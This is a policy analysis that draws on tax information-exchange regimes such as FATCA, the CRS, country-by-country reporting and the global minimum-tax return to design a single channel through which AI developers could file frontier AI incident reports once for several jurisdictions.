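The recipient checks each file in two stages. It first checks that it can download, decrypt and open the file, and that the file contains no virus and fits the schema. It then checks individual records for errors, such as a nonzero balance in an account that the bank has marked as closed. It sends back a status message that accepts or rejects the file and lists any errors by code.

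The OECD's *Common Reporting Standard Status Message XML Schema* (2019) follows an exchange from Canada to France:

1. Canada sends a file. France cannot decrypt it and rejects it.
2. Canada encrypts the file properly and sends it again under a new identifier. France can now open it, but it does not fit the schema, so France rejects it again.
3. Canada repairs the structure and resends the file. France finds minor errors in ten records, accepts the file and lists the errors.
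4. Canada sends a correction that contains only those ten records. France finds no further errors and accepts it.

Every record has its own identifier. A corrected record gets a new one and must cite the identifier of the version it replaces, which has to be the latest version, not the original, so the recipient can tell which correction is newer if two arrive in the wrong order. If a correction is missing, the recipient should wait a while and then contact the sender.

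These checks cover only form, so a balance reported as £40,000 instead of £400,000 passes all of them. Authorities have to raise questions of substance through their ordinary means of communication. If the receiving authority has reason to believe that a bank has reported wrongly, it notifies the bank's home authority, which deals with the bank under domestic law, as in FATCA.

An AI incident channel could use the chain of identifiers almost unchanged. Developers learn more as they investigate, so each office would need to know which version of a report it had. Tax authorities should wait to send corrections until the recipient has accepted the original file or 15 days have passed. That rule would have to change, because in an AI emergency a correction may be more urgent than the original report. The automatic checks would also catch much less, because the worst errors in an incident report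 would probably be in the description of what happened.

### Who checks the tax authorities

The CRS has no equivalent of FATCA's 30 percent withholding tax. If a government passes weak laws or never inspects its banks, its partners can complain or suspend exchange, but they cannot take money from the banks. Most of the pressure to comply comes from the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which has over 170 members according to the OECD (2026). The G20 asked it to monitor and review how jurisdictions carry out the standard.

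The Global Forum asked all its members except developing countries without a financial centre to commit to a starting date. Ninety-nine jurisdictions committed to begin in 2017 or 2018. Another 27 later chose dates between 2019 and 2027, according to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard*. Most of those 27 are developing countries that joined because they wanted the data. This is encouraging for an AI incident-reporting channel, which would also have to attract members through the information it offers.

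In its peer reviews, the Global Forum examines law and practice separately. It also assesses confidentiality. For the legal review, it determines whether domestic law requires banks to carry out the full set of checks and reports, and whether the jurisdiction has the agreements it needs with its partners. According to the OECD's 2025 peer review update, the Global Forum had assessed 118 jurisdictions by November 2025. It rated the legal frameworks of 114 as "In Place" or "In Place But Needs Improvement", found fundamental deficiencies in two others, and found that two had no legal framework.

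The review of effectiveness looks at whether the authority makes sure that banks comply and whether its exchanges run smoothly. Of 108 jurisdictions, the Global Forum rated 68 "On Track", 19 "Partially Compliant" and 21 "Non-Compliant". So although 97 percent had an acceptable legal framework, only 63 percent were enforcing it well enough. "On Track" is also a fairly lenient rating, since a compliance programme only has to appear to be heading in the right direction. A second round, which began in 2023 and covers the first 99 jurisdictions, includes visits by assessors from other jurisdictions. Its results were due in 2026.

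Designers of a report-once channel should worry about the gap between law and practice. If the EU lets a developer file only in California, it depends on California to notice when the developer doesn't file. A review of California's statute would not show whether the state's emergency office has staff with the skill and time to do that. Reviewers could instead send the office a mock incident report and measure how long it takes to reach the other authorities.

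### Why the United States stays outside

More than 100 jurisdictions have committed to the CRS, including every major economy and financial centre except the United States, according to *Should the United States Adopt CRS?*. The Global Forum gave the official explanation in October 2014, in a footnote to its list of commitments that the Center for Global Development has reproduced. It noted that the United States would exchange information automatically under FATCA from 2015 and had signed agreements to do so. Four years later, it reported that all jurisdictions it had asked to commit had done so, "except the United States". Knobel welcomed this statement as overdue in *The US can be blacklisted under the OECD's new rules*.

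The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, objects that the United States sends much less data than it receives, which is true even under the reciprocal agreements. The group concedes that the American position looks defensible at first glance, because FATCA and the CRS are technically similar. The United States also has little to gain by joining the CRS, since it already obtains data on Americans' foreign accounts and membership would mainly oblige its own banks to collect more for other governments.

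The CRS has survived without the United States because many other jurisdictions hold foreigners' money. A channel for AI incident reports probably could not, since many of the largest developers are in California. If the American states stayed out, the remaining members would have very few reports to forward.

Banks outside the United States have to comply with both systems. Suppose the American saver moves from Leeds to Lyon and keeps her British account. She is still a US citizen and now lives in France, so her bank reports the account to HMRC under both FATCA and the CRS. HMRC then sends one record to the IRS through IDES and another, with nearly the same facts, to France through the CTS.

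Some tax authorities let banks file a single return for both FATCA and the CRS. BearingPoint's *User Guide FATCA CRS (FC) XML Schema v2.2* (2021) describes a portal where the bank enters the shared information once and adds the parts that only one system uses, such as FATCA's "substantial owners" of a company or the CRS's "controlling persons". The authority then prepares separate files for the IRS and the CRS partners. BearingPoint calls the combined return one of the portal's unique features, which suggests that separate returns are normal elsewhere.

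So even a bank that deals with a single authority may have to fill in two forms. The authority can combine them, but it then has to maintain its own schema and decide whether to issue a new version to the banks whenever the IRS or the OECD changes theirs. An AI office that offered developers one form for Californian and European purposes would have to do the same.

### Changing a standard that is already in use

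The OECD amended the CRS in 2023, partly to bring new kinds of financial assets into reporting. The multilateral agreement lists the data that authorities exchange, and changing it requires the written consent of every authority for which it is in effect. The OECD instead drafted an addendum that applies only to those who sign it. The OECD explains that the addendum adds the new items to the existing exchange. RegFollower reported that 55 jurisdictions had signed by 25 July 2025 and 72 by 3 March 2026. Jurisdictions that had not signed could go on exchanging the original items.

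The file format cannot vary in this way, because every recipient has to be able to open the files it receives. The format therefore changes on a single date. The OECD published a guide to the new version, *Amended Common Reporting Standard XML Schema*, in October 2024. IRD's *CRS XML Schemas*, a notice from the tax authority of Trinidad and Tobago, keeps the old version in use until 31 December 2026 and requires the new one from 1 January 2027. Tax authorities and banks had about 27 months to prepare. A new version of the status message takes effect on the same day, according to the OECD's *Common Reporting Standard Status Message XML Schema*.

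The OECD wrote a separate standard for most crypto-assets, the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework. The framework has its own multilateral agreement, which, according to the OECD's commentary, uses the same procedure: jurisdictions submit notifications, and the agreement is activated between pairs of them. By December 2025, 75 jurisdictions had committed to the framework, and the first exchanges are due in 2027.

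Four years will pass between the 2023 amendments and their first use in exchanges. Tax authorities can tolerate that delay, but the kinds of incident that AI models cause may change several times in that time. An AI agreement would work better if it kept its list of reportable items in an annex that the authorities could update by majority vote, and required unanimity only for changes to the rules on who must forward reports and who may see them.

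## Reports about the filer itself, and local filing when exchange fails

An AI developer that reports an incident describes its own mishap, so it has more reason to care who reads the report and what they do with it than a bank reporting on its customers under FATCA or the CRS. Large multinational companies are in a similar position under country-by-country reporting, which the OECD and G20 countries set up as Action 13 of their project against base erosion and profit shifting (the ways companies move profits to low-tax places). The parent company files one report a year about the whole group, and its home authority sends it to the other countries where the group operates.

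Under FATCA, a bank whose government fails to forward its data may eventually stop being treated as compliant. The remedy in country-by-country reporting is more direct. A country that does not receive a report can sometimes demand one from the multinational group's local subsidiary.

### What the parent files and who receives it

The core text is the OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting Implementation Package* (2015), which contains a model law for governments to adapt and a model exchange agreement. The reporting duty applies to multinational groups whose revenue reached €750 million in the previous financial year. The United States set its threshold at $850 million, according to FM magazine's *US, OECD issue country-by-country reporting guidance* (2016).

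For each country where it operates, the group gives its revenue, profit or loss before tax, income tax paid and accrued, stated capital, accumulated earnings, number of employees and tangible assets. It also lists every company in the group, with its tax residence and main business.

Suppose a Canadian engineering group has subsidiaries in France and Chile, and all three countries follow the model texts. The parent must file its report for calendar year 2026 in Canada by the end of 2027, 12 months after the year ends. Canada must forward the report by 31 March 2028, which is the 15-month limit, though a country has 18 months in its first year of exchange. The French subsidiary must tell the French authority by the end of 2026 which company will file and where. French officials then know which reports to expect from Canada and can notice if one is missing. AI authorities could ask developers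 for a similar notice, but it would not reveal a missing incident report, because nobody knows in advance when an incident will happen.

Canada sends the whole report to every partner country where the group lists a subsidiary or taxable branch, so French officials also see the figures for Chile. An AI channel could route reports in much the same way if developers listed the places where they offer a model.

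The agreement lets recipients use the report only to assess the risk that a group is shifting profits, and for economic and statistical analysis. If the report shows large profits in a country where the group has no employees, French officials can ask questions and open an audit, but they cannot raise the group's tax bill based on the report alone. If they do, France has to give up the increase when the two governments discuss the case. Developers would probably want a similar rule, under which an incident report can start an investigation but cannot by itself prove a violation.

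By September 2025, more than 120 jurisdictions had passed laws that require these reports, and more than 4,900 bilateral exchange relationships were in place, according to the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through Country-by-Country Reporting* (2025). A country that joins can wait years for its first reports. The OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024) gives the example of a country that ratified the underlying tax convention on 1 September 2019 and would ordinarily receive its first reports in March 2023 at the earliest. If it also declared that the convention should apply to earlier years, it could receive reports in March 2020 from countries that had made the same declaration.

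### When a host country may demand its own report

Under the OECD's model law, France may require the French subsidiary to file the group's report in three situations:

1. Canada does not oblige the parent to file one.
2. Canada and France have a treaty that permits automatic exchange of tax information, but by the filing deadline they have no agreement in effect to exchange these reports.
3. Canada has such an agreement with France but there has been a "systemic failure" to exchange, and the French authority has notified the subsidiary of it.

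All three are narrower than they look. The OECD explains that the absence of a duty at home counts only if the home country's law falls short of the international standard. If Canada exempts a group in a way the standard allows, France cannot demand a report under its local filing rules.

The second situation applies only if the two countries have a treaty that permits automatic exchange. Without one, the host country receives nothing from the home authority and cannot demand a local report on that ground either. The Tax Justice Network has argued that the OECD wanted these conditions to limit access to the reports, including access by developing countries' tax authorities. It advised countries to demand a local report whenever exchange does not deliver one, whatever the reason. The OECD's approach gives countries a reason to join a treaty, which also binds them to confidentiality, but a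 country that cannot find a willing treaty partner does not get the report.

Systemic failure means that a country with an agreement in effect has suspended exchange for a reason the agreement does not allow, or has persistently failed to send reports it holds. A single late report would hardly qualify. France must consult Canada before finding that Canada has failed in this way, and must then notify the OECD secretariat, which informs the other authorities. This is a reasonable way to treat another government over annual statistics, but it would be much too slow for AI incidents, where a missing report may be the only one that year.

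If Canada suspends exchange because France has leaked or misused reports, the suspension does not count as a systemic failure, since the agreement permits it. The French authority therefore cannot use the systemic-failure rule to get the withheld reports from the subsidiary. An AI agreement should include the same exception, because otherwise an office that mishandled reports could keep collecting them directly from developers.

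Local filing can also produce duplicates. Suppose a host country requires local reports nine months after the end of the year, and its exchange agreement with the parent's country takes effect two months later. The subsidiary has then filed a report that the host will also receive from abroad. The OECD therefore encourages countries to set the local deadline at least 12 months after the year ends, and would accept 15 months, which is about when exchanged reports arrive. EU law requires member states to use 12 months. The OECD also encourages host countries to accept the information the parent filed at home, so that the subsidiary doesn't have to rewrite it.

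Under the standard, host countries outside the EU are not meant to forward locally filed reports automatically. If they did, each authority might receive several versions of the same group's report, with no obvious way to tell which to use.

Viet Nam uses a different fallback. According to the OECD's *Country-specific information on Country-by-Country reporting implementation*, a Vietnamese subsidiary whose parent must file at home should, with some exceptions, obtain a copy of the parent's report and be ready to hand it over on request. The tax authority does not have to show that exchange has failed. A similar rule for AI incidents would get reports to authorities quickly, but more copies of a sensitive report would circulate within the company.

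### Filing through a surrogate

If the parent's country does not collect or exchange a group's report, the group could have to file in every country where it has a subsidiary. To avoid this, it may appoint one of its companies as a surrogate parent to file for the whole group.

Suppose Canada has no agreement in effect with France or Chile, and the group appoints its Dutch subsidiary as surrogate. The Dutch filing replaces the French one if the Netherlands requires such reports and has an exchange agreement in effect with France, and if the Dutch company files on time. The Dutch company must also have told its own authority that it is the surrogate, and the French subsidiary must have told the French authority where the report will come from. The same test applies separately to Chile, so the group still has to file there if the Netherlands has no agreement with Chile.

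The OECD added a transitional version for countries whose reporting requirements began after 2016. A parent company in one of these countries could voluntarily file at home for 2016, and other countries would accept that report in place of local ones. The home country had to have its reporting law in place by the first filing deadline, but the law did not have to require a report for 2016.

### The minimum-tax return

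The global minimum tax is meant to make large multinationals pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in each country. To check this, tax authorities need the GloBE Information Return, which is much more complicated than the country-by-country report. By default, every company in the group must file the return with its own tax authority. According to the OECD's *Tax challenges arising from the digitalisation of the economy*, a company is exempt if the parent, or another company that the group designates, files on time in a country that has a qualifying exchange agreement with the company's own country. If there is no such agreement, whatever the reason, the company must still file locally. The filer therefore has to make up for every missing agreement, whereas country-by-country reporting leaves some of those gaps to the host country.

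The return is due 15 months after the financial year ends, or 18 months in the first year (EY, 2026). Groups that use the calendar year therefore had to file their 2024 returns by 30 June 2026. The authorities were to exchange them by 31 December 2026, with each country receiving only the parts relevant to it.

Six weeks before the filing deadline, the exchange network was far from complete. KPMG's *OECD Clarifies GloBE Information Return Central Filing* (2026) counted 38 jurisdictions that had applied the tax from 2024. Only 28 of them had signed the multilateral exchange agreement, and some of those had not activated it with their partners. EU members exchange returns with one another under a separate directive, which six of the 23 members concerned had not fully put into national law. Several jurisdictions had no portal yet for receiving returns. Because governments were late, a group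 that had planned to file once could have owed returns in many countries.

On 18 May 2026 the OECD published a "common understanding" to prevent this. Governments agreed to waive penalties or hold off enforcing local filing if a group had filed centrally in a country that was ready, according to the OECD's *Global Minimum Tax release of a common understanding of implementing jurisdictions* (2026). Thirty-three of the 38 jurisdictions joined, though Greece and Poland gave the relief only for returns filed in other EU countries. The Bahamas, North Macedonia, Slovakia and Vietnam stayed out, and Cyprus was not part of the process. At that point Slovakia could receive returns from abroad but not send them, according to KPMG, citing the OECD website.

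The rules kept changing almost until the deadline. On 8 June the OECD issued workarounds for the file format and switched off some of the automatic checks, according to the tax tracker OECDPillars (2026). On 25 June, five days before returns were due, it revised the common understanding, according to Orbitax's *OECD Issues Revised Common Understanding on GloBE Information Return Filing Relief* (2026). KPMG's *OECD* (2026) reported in July that tax administrations in several jurisdictions had also extended deadlines.

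Orbitax's *The First Pillar Two Filing Report* (2026) gives some idea of the work that remained. Orbitax sells filing software, and its clients prepared or submitted more than 1,700 filings in 34 jurisdictions. Over 60 percent of the activity consisted of notifications and self-assessment returns, and less than 40 percent was the information return itself. Central filing was never supposed to replace the self-assessment returns, but the notifications exist largely to tell each authority where the central return is. A company that can file its report once may still have to send a short form to every authority.

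The exchanges were not yet due in early December 2026, and no authority appears to have published results. The first filing season has therefore tested whether companies can file centrally, but not yet whether every government forwards what it received.

### Suspending the local duty and reviving it

Both systems suspend the duty to file locally while exchange works and restore it when exchange fails, although country-by-country reporting recognises only some failures. Britain's version for the first minimum-tax returns is the easiest to copy. According to HMRC's *Global Information Return (GIR) Filing and Exchange* (2026), HMRC would generally not ask a group for a local return if the group filed on time in a listed country and sent HMRC a notice saying where. If HMRC has not received the return from the other authority within six months of the filing deadline, it may contact the group,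 enforce local filing and start charging late penalties. HMRC only has to check whether the return arrived in time, and need not decide whether another government has failed systemically. AI authorities could use the same test with a time limit of hours instead of months.

Like a bank under FATCA, the filer depends on an authority to forward its file and cannot see whether the authority has done so. Under the British arrangement, a group that filed in June may not find out until the end of December that it has to file again.

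In 2026 even the promised relief was uncertain, because governments offered it only as far as their domestic law allowed. KPMG pointed out that nobody had said which countries' laws would limit it. Some tax choices are valid only if a group makes them in the return by the deadline, and one is available only in the first year. If a country waived the penalty for not filing locally but did not recognise a choice made in the central return, the group could permanently lose money. KPMG suggested that it might be prudent for groups in doubt to file locally as well, although central filing was meant to remove that duplication.

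Groups also risked penalties over the notices themselves. In Britain, a notice was valid only if the other country already had an exchange agreement with HMRC when the group submitted the notice. Many groups could not meet that condition and had to rely on HMRC's promise to reduce the penalty to nil. Bloomberg Government's *‘Last Mile’ of Pillar Two Compliance Challenges Multinationals* warned that a penalty of €5,000 per company for an incorrect notice could become a significant liability. A group with 200 companies would owe €1 million. Local filing also spreads sensitive information about the whole group more widely, a concern that Bloomberg Government's *Looming Global Minimal Tax Deadlines Require Clarity and Urgency* described as unresolved since the project began.

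A designer can reduce these burdens while keeping local filing as a fallback. The recipient should notify the filer as soon as a forwarded report is overdue, and the filer's time to respond should start only with that notice. The filer should be able to respond by sending a copy of the report it already filed at home, and should face no penalty for the period before the notice. Belgium has promised part of this for the minimum-tax return. Bloomberg Tax's *Belgium MOF Clarifies Common Understanding on Filing, Exchanging GloBE Information Returns* (2026) reports that if a centrally filed return does not arrive by 31 December, Belgium will give notice and set a filing deadline.

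## What the tax channels achieved and what they cost

In 2024, tax authorities automatically exchanged data on 171 million financial accounts that held almost €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). No worldwide total for 2025 seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but some regional figures have. African tax authorities received data on nearly 3 million accounts worth €259 billion in 2025, according to the OECD's *Continued progress on transparency and exchange of information for tax purposes*. Latin American authorities received data on more than 5 million accounts worth €463 billion, according to RegFollower.

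The average account in the 2024 total held about €76,000, so many of the records probably describe ordinary savings that nobody was hiding. An account also counts towards the total whether or not anyone at the receiving end looks at its record. The totals are good evidence that more than a hundred governments can run such a system year after year, but not that anyone paid more tax because of it.

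Developing countries appear to gain from joining the CRS. In 2024 they sent data on 21 million accounts worth €440 billion and received data on 53 million worth €2.7 trillion, about six times as much by value, according to Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026). An AI office in a place with few frontier developers would gain in the same way, by receiving more incident reports than it sent.

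### What the €135 billion counts

By December 2025, the Global Forum's members had identified at least €135 billion in additional tax, interest and penalties since 2009, when the G20 began its campaign against bank secrecy. About €48 billion of that went to developing countries. The OECD's *Further advances on tax transparency brought Asian countries EUR 1.6 billion* (2026) puts the amount identified by Asian countries at €25.7 billion, or 18 percent of the worldwide total, which implies that the total has since grown to roughly €143 billion.

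Automatic exchange produced only part of this money. The OECD's total also includes money from exchange on request, offshore investigations and voluntary disclosure programmes, in which people report income they had hidden. One Italian disclosure scheme brought in €5.6 billion, according to International Tax Review's *Tax evasion clampdown draws in €14 billion, says OECD*, when the worldwide total was still €14 billion.

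The dates are another reason for caution. The OECD (2018) put the total at €93 billion by June 2018, nine months after the first CRS exchanges, so more than two thirds of the €135 billion came in before tax authorities had much time to use the new data. Some of that early money is probably still due to the CRS, because customers who knew their banks would soon report them had a reason to confess first. In 2019 the OECD attributed more than €95 billion to voluntary disclosure in the run-up to automatic exchange, according to the tax policy site Austaxpolicy. But FATCA and national investigations were also putting pressure on tax evaders at the time, and the running total combines the effects of all three.

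The figure may also be too high, because it may include tax that governments have assessed but will never receive. The OECD (2024) described an earlier total of €126 billion as "assessed or collected". The figure may be too low because, when someone quietly starts declaring foreign interest on an ordinary tax return, the tax authority may not know that exchange was the reason and may not count the money.

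The early disclosures are mildly encouraging for an AI channel, because a developer that expects California regulators to tell EU regulators about an incident has less reason to omit it from its own reports to the EU.

### Money that left tax havens

*Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) estimates the effect of the CRS by using deposits outside tax havens as a rough guide to how haven deposits would have developed without it. The study used these deposits because the CRS should not have driven money out of those places. According to the EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion by individuals*, the data came from the Bank for International Settlements and covered 2014 to 2017.

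On this comparison, the CRS reduced foreign deposits in tax havens by 11.5 percent, or about $45 billion. Casi and colleagues found that foreign deposits in the United States, which had not joined the CRS, rose by about $55 billion over the same period. The timing suggests that some people moved their money from tax havens to the United States, but this can't be confirmed because the data only include totals between pairs of countries.

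The study measures a short-term effect. Its data end in the year exchanges began, so it mostly captures people who reacted to the prospect of exchange. It also covers only deposits, while wealthy people keep much of their money in shares and bonds.

Other money went into assets that banks do not report. Parrinello (2026) reviewed ten years of research on the CRS in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*, written for the EU Tax Observatory, a research group. According to the review, about 9 percent of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016 ended up in British property, which the CRS does not cover. That was about $45 billion. The fall in deposits was about the same size, but this is a coincidence, since the two studies measured different things.

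Some people kept their foreign accounts and bought citizenship in another country, sometimes for as little as $100,000. If they show the bank their new passport, it may report the account to the wrong government. Bank deposits in tax havens from countries that sell citizenship rose by about 50 percent after the schemes began, according to research that Parrinello cites.

An AI developer could describe a borderline event so that it falls just outside the legal definition. This would be the closest equivalent to a saver buying a flat in London to avoid reporting. The developer could not move an incident abroad, as a saver can move a deposit.

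### The Danish study

A fall in tax haven deposits looks the same in banking statistics whether the owners brought the money home and declared it or hid it somewhere else. Researchers need to follow individuals to tell the two apart.

Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2024) did this for Denmark in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*. According to the EU Tax Observatory's summary, they matched every report that foreign banks sent to the Danish authorities with records of income, wealth and cross-border bank transfers for the whole population. The Danish tax agency also helped them collect new audit data. They could therefore distinguish people who brought money home from those who began to declare foreign income and those whom auditors caught with the help of the new reports.

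They found large effects in all three groups, and the largest came from people bringing money home. They estimated that automatic exchange had closed about 70 percent of Denmark's offshore tax gap, the tax that residents owed on foreign wealth but did not pay. This is the best evidence that a channel of this kind can work. It is still an estimate, because nobody can directly observe how much people were hiding before the reports began. The team issued a new version of the paper in September 2026.

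Denmark may also be an unusually favourable case. The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warns that the findings do not necessarily extend to other countries, and that developing countries with less capacity to process the reports may benefit less. A tax authority gets more from foreign reports if it can match them to detailed records on every resident.

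Offshore wealth worldwide has not fallen, according to Parrinello. This is compatible with the Danish result, since much of the money stayed where it was but tax authorities can now see more of it. Before the reforms, owners failed to report more than 90 percent of offshore financial wealth.

### Wealth that the reports still miss

Preliminary work at the EU Tax Observatory suggests that institutions in tax havens report about 40 percent less wealth under the CRS than is held there. Companies and trusts seem to account for much of the problem. In data from 16 countries, they held 3 percent of the reported accounts but 48 percent of the money. Tax authorities could match 82 to 96 percent of accounts that individuals held directly. In Denmark and Great Britain, they could match only 60 percent of the reportable passive entities, which mainly hold investments, to their true owners.

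About half of the money in companies and trusts belonged to "active" companies, which do not have to reveal their owners because they supposedly run real businesses. The customer declares whether the company is active, and the bank checks the declaration. A bank that wants to keep the customer or avoid the extra work has little reason to check carefully.

Parrinello also describes a study of leaked accounts from a bank in the Isle of Man. The bank was exempt from reporting 81 percent of the wealth that residents of CRS countries kept there, because the CRS let it pass that duty to funds, trust companies and similar firms. Clients controlled some of these firms, so they were in effect reporting on themselves.

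AI developers would do so in every case, which makes this a more worrying precedent than anything about ordinary banks. If a report leaves out the important part, forwarding it does not supply what is missing. A home authority would need an independent source, such as staff who can report concerns safely or an auditor with access to the developer's records.

The CRS increased the return of money to owners' home countries by up to 73 percent where havens enforced it strongly, according to a 2023 study by Alstadsæter and three colleagues that Parrinello cites. The study found no response where enforcement was weak, so the gap between law and practice that the Global Forum's reviewers found probably costs governments money.

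### Data that the IRS could not match

The United States is the clearest example of a government that received the data but used little of it. The IRS can compare the foreign banks' reports with Form 8938, which taxpayers with enough foreign assets attach to their tax returns. If a bank reports an account and the owner doesn't, the IRS has a lead. But it must first establish that the two documents concern the same person.

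The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined 34.2 million bank reports for tax years 2016 to 2019 in *Additional Actions Are Needed to Address Non-Filing and Non-Reporting Compliance* (2022). Model 1 countries accounted for 87 percent of them. Only 44 percent of the reports had a valid taxpayer number, meaning one that appears in the US Social Security database. Another 48 percent had an invalid number, and 7 percent had none.

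| Tax year | Bank reports | Number missing | Number invalid | Number valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6.9 million | 9% | 46% | 45% |
| 2017 | 10.1 million | 16% | 45% | 39% |
| 2018 | 8.9 million | 2% | 51% | 48% |
| 2019 | 8.3 million | 1% | 52% | 48% |

By 2019, banks rarely left the taxpayer identification number field empty, but the share of valid numbers was only slightly higher than in 2016. Some banks appear to have entered anything the form would accept. The IRS later required banks in Model 1 countries to correct numbers whose pattern showed they were false, according to updates to *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

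The banks had some excuse for omitting the numbers. Many Americans abroad had opened their accounts long before anyone asked for a US taxpayer number. The IRS had also agreed not to treat banks in Model 1 countries as significantly non-compliant for 2017 to 2019 solely because the number was missing. From 2020 it offered them codes to explain common cases, such as a dormant account. TIGTA worried that the codes would encourage banks to go on omitting numbers, but the IRS replied that a code did not excuse the omission. The IRS also refused to remind Model 1 countries of the requirement, saying they already knew about it.

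Taxpayers' forms were no easier to match. The bank's identifying number is optional on Form 8938, and fewer than 3 percent of the 1.8 million forms for those years included a valid one. The IRS could not give the auditors accurate account balances because some reports had misplaced decimal points or currency conversion errors.

An AI channel could avoid most of this with little effort. The home authority could number each incident when the first report arrives, and every office and later filing could use that number. The form should also let a developer answer "not yet known", because an office can follow up on an admitted gap more easily than on an invented answer.

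### 405 taxpayers and 12 examinations

TIGTA's *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026) describes an IRS campaign against people with very large foreign accounts who had not filed Form 8938 for tax years 2019 to 2021. The IRS's filters picked out 1,609 taxpayers. Staff dropped 447 because of problems such as invalid taxpayer numbers and found that another 757 had reported their accounts on a different form. That left 405 who appeared to have broken the rules.

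The IRS referred 164 of the taxpayers for possible examination and examined 12. Most of those examinations changed nothing, but five led to $39.7 million in additional tax and $80,000 in penalties. The other 241 received letters, most of which did not ask for a reply. Thirty-four of them then filed amended returns, which added nearly $1.4 million in tax. None of the 241 had to pay the $10,000 penalty for failing to file.

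The audit puts the 405 taxpayers' foreign balances at nearly $6.2 trillion, but three taxpayers accounted for nearly $6 trillion of that. According to a footnote, the auditors removed those three as outliers before calculating average balances of $1.3 billion for the 164 and $377 million for the 241, which imply a total of only about $300 billion. TIGTA does not say that the three taxpayers' balances were wrong, but they almost certainly were. An IRS official had told a Senate subcommittee in 2021 that, on a preliminary analysis, all the assets Americans reported abroad for 2017 came to $3.7 trillion. The $6.2 trillion is therefore not a reliable measure of hidden wealth.

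The IRS had spent almost $683 million on FATCA by the end of the 2024 fiscal year. About 60 percent of the $574 million it had spent by 2020 went to information technology. Congress had expected the law to raise $8.7 billion by then and had included no money for implementation. In January 2016, the IRS drew up a comprehensive plan for using the data, but it had abandoned the plan by October 2018, partly because it lacked resources.

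Comparing the $683 million that the IRS spent with only the roughly $41 million that this campaign produced would understate what FATCA achieved. Between 2014 and 2022, payers also withheld more than $4 billion, about six times what the IRS spent, from foreign institutions that did not take part in FATCA, although the IRS says that the law's purpose is disclosure, not revenue from withholding. The audits also do not measure how many people started paying tax because they knew that their banks would report them.

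The IRS says this is where the main benefit lies. In 2021 one of its deputy commissioners pointed out that filings of the FBAR, a separate foreign account form sent to the Treasury's financial crimes office, had risen from 538,000 in 2010 to 1.4 million in 2019. The rise is consistent with the claim, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of it FATCA caused. In 2026 TIGTA objected that a different law requires the FBAR, and that the IRS could not show that its letters had increased FBAR filings.

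The IRS disagreed with two of TIGTA's three recommendations in 2026 and accepted part of the third. It would not impose penalties automatically, because it considers each taxpayer's circumstances in an examination. TIGTA replied that the law does not require an examination first and that the IRS had not examined 393 of the 405. The IRS also declined to adopt new measures of FATCA's effect, saying that it treats the data like any other third-party reports. Officials said that other divisions used the data, but they could not provide supporting figures.

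The campaign's officials attributed the small number of examinations to limited resources and competing priorities. This explanation had some merit, since the division responsible lost 742 revenue agents in the 2025 fiscal year. But the 12 examinations led to an average of $3.3 million in additional tax each, so the IRS probably gave up more money than it saved by conducting so few.

The OECD has acknowledged that exchange will have limited impact unless tax authorities can use the information. For AI incidents, each receiving office would need at least one person who understands the reports and has time to act on them. An AI channel would carry too few reports for a statistical study like the Danish one, so its members would have to judge its results case by case. They should record from the start what each recipient did with each report and how soon.

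### What banks and Americans abroad paid

Nobody seems to have a reliable total for what banks have spent on the two systems, but the work is spread across many institutions. Nearly 380,000 foreign institutions had registered under FATCA by March 2021, but only a quarter had ever filed a report, according to TIGTA. Many of the others had no accounts to report, though they still had to register, and many had to check their customers to find out whether they had any reportable accounts.

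GAO found that foreign banks had closed Americans' accounts or refused to open new ones because of FATCA's costs and risks. The State Department allowed 1,601 people to give up US citizenship in 2011 and 4,449 in 2016, and GAO attributed the rise partly to these difficulties. GAO relied on documents, focus groups and interviews, including interviews with more than 20 Americans abroad. This evidence shows that banks turned people away, but not how often.

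The agreements removed much of the legal risk for banks, but banks still avoided the customers who created the compliance work. An AI developer might similarly keep a model out of a small market to avoid another reporting duty. A report-once channel would make that less likely, because a country that joined would receive the report developers already file.

FATCA required some taxpayers to file a second form alongside the FBAR. They file Form 8938 if their foreign assets exceed a threshold that starts at $50,000, and the FBAR if their foreign accounts exceed $10,000. Both forms go to offices of the Treasury. In the 2015 and 2016 tax years, close to 75 percent of the people who filed Form 8938 also filed an FBAR.

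The duplication persists because the law restricts how the government may use the information. GAO explained that Congress would have to change it before the government could use FATCA data to prevent and detect financial crime. In 2019, GAO suggested that Congress make that change and align the two forms' thresholds and the assets they cover. Congress had not acted by February 2026.

The same thing could easily happen to AI developers. If California's emergency office may use an incident report only to respond to emergencies, New York's financial regulator will want its own report for enforcement, even if the two contain the same facts. The agreement would have to list each recipient's permitted uses of a forwarded report, including every purpose for which that recipient now collects its own reports.

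## Who must be told of a frontier AI incident today, and how fast

A report-once channel would replace filings required by four laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act. The table below compares them. Its California entries follow the reporting section reproduced by Counsel Stack, except the maximum penalty, which comes from Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The New York entries follow the State Senate's published reporting rules and its *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). The Illinois entries follow the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315. The last column combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice.

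| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Time runs from when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | learns enough to reasonably believe that it happened | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
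| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
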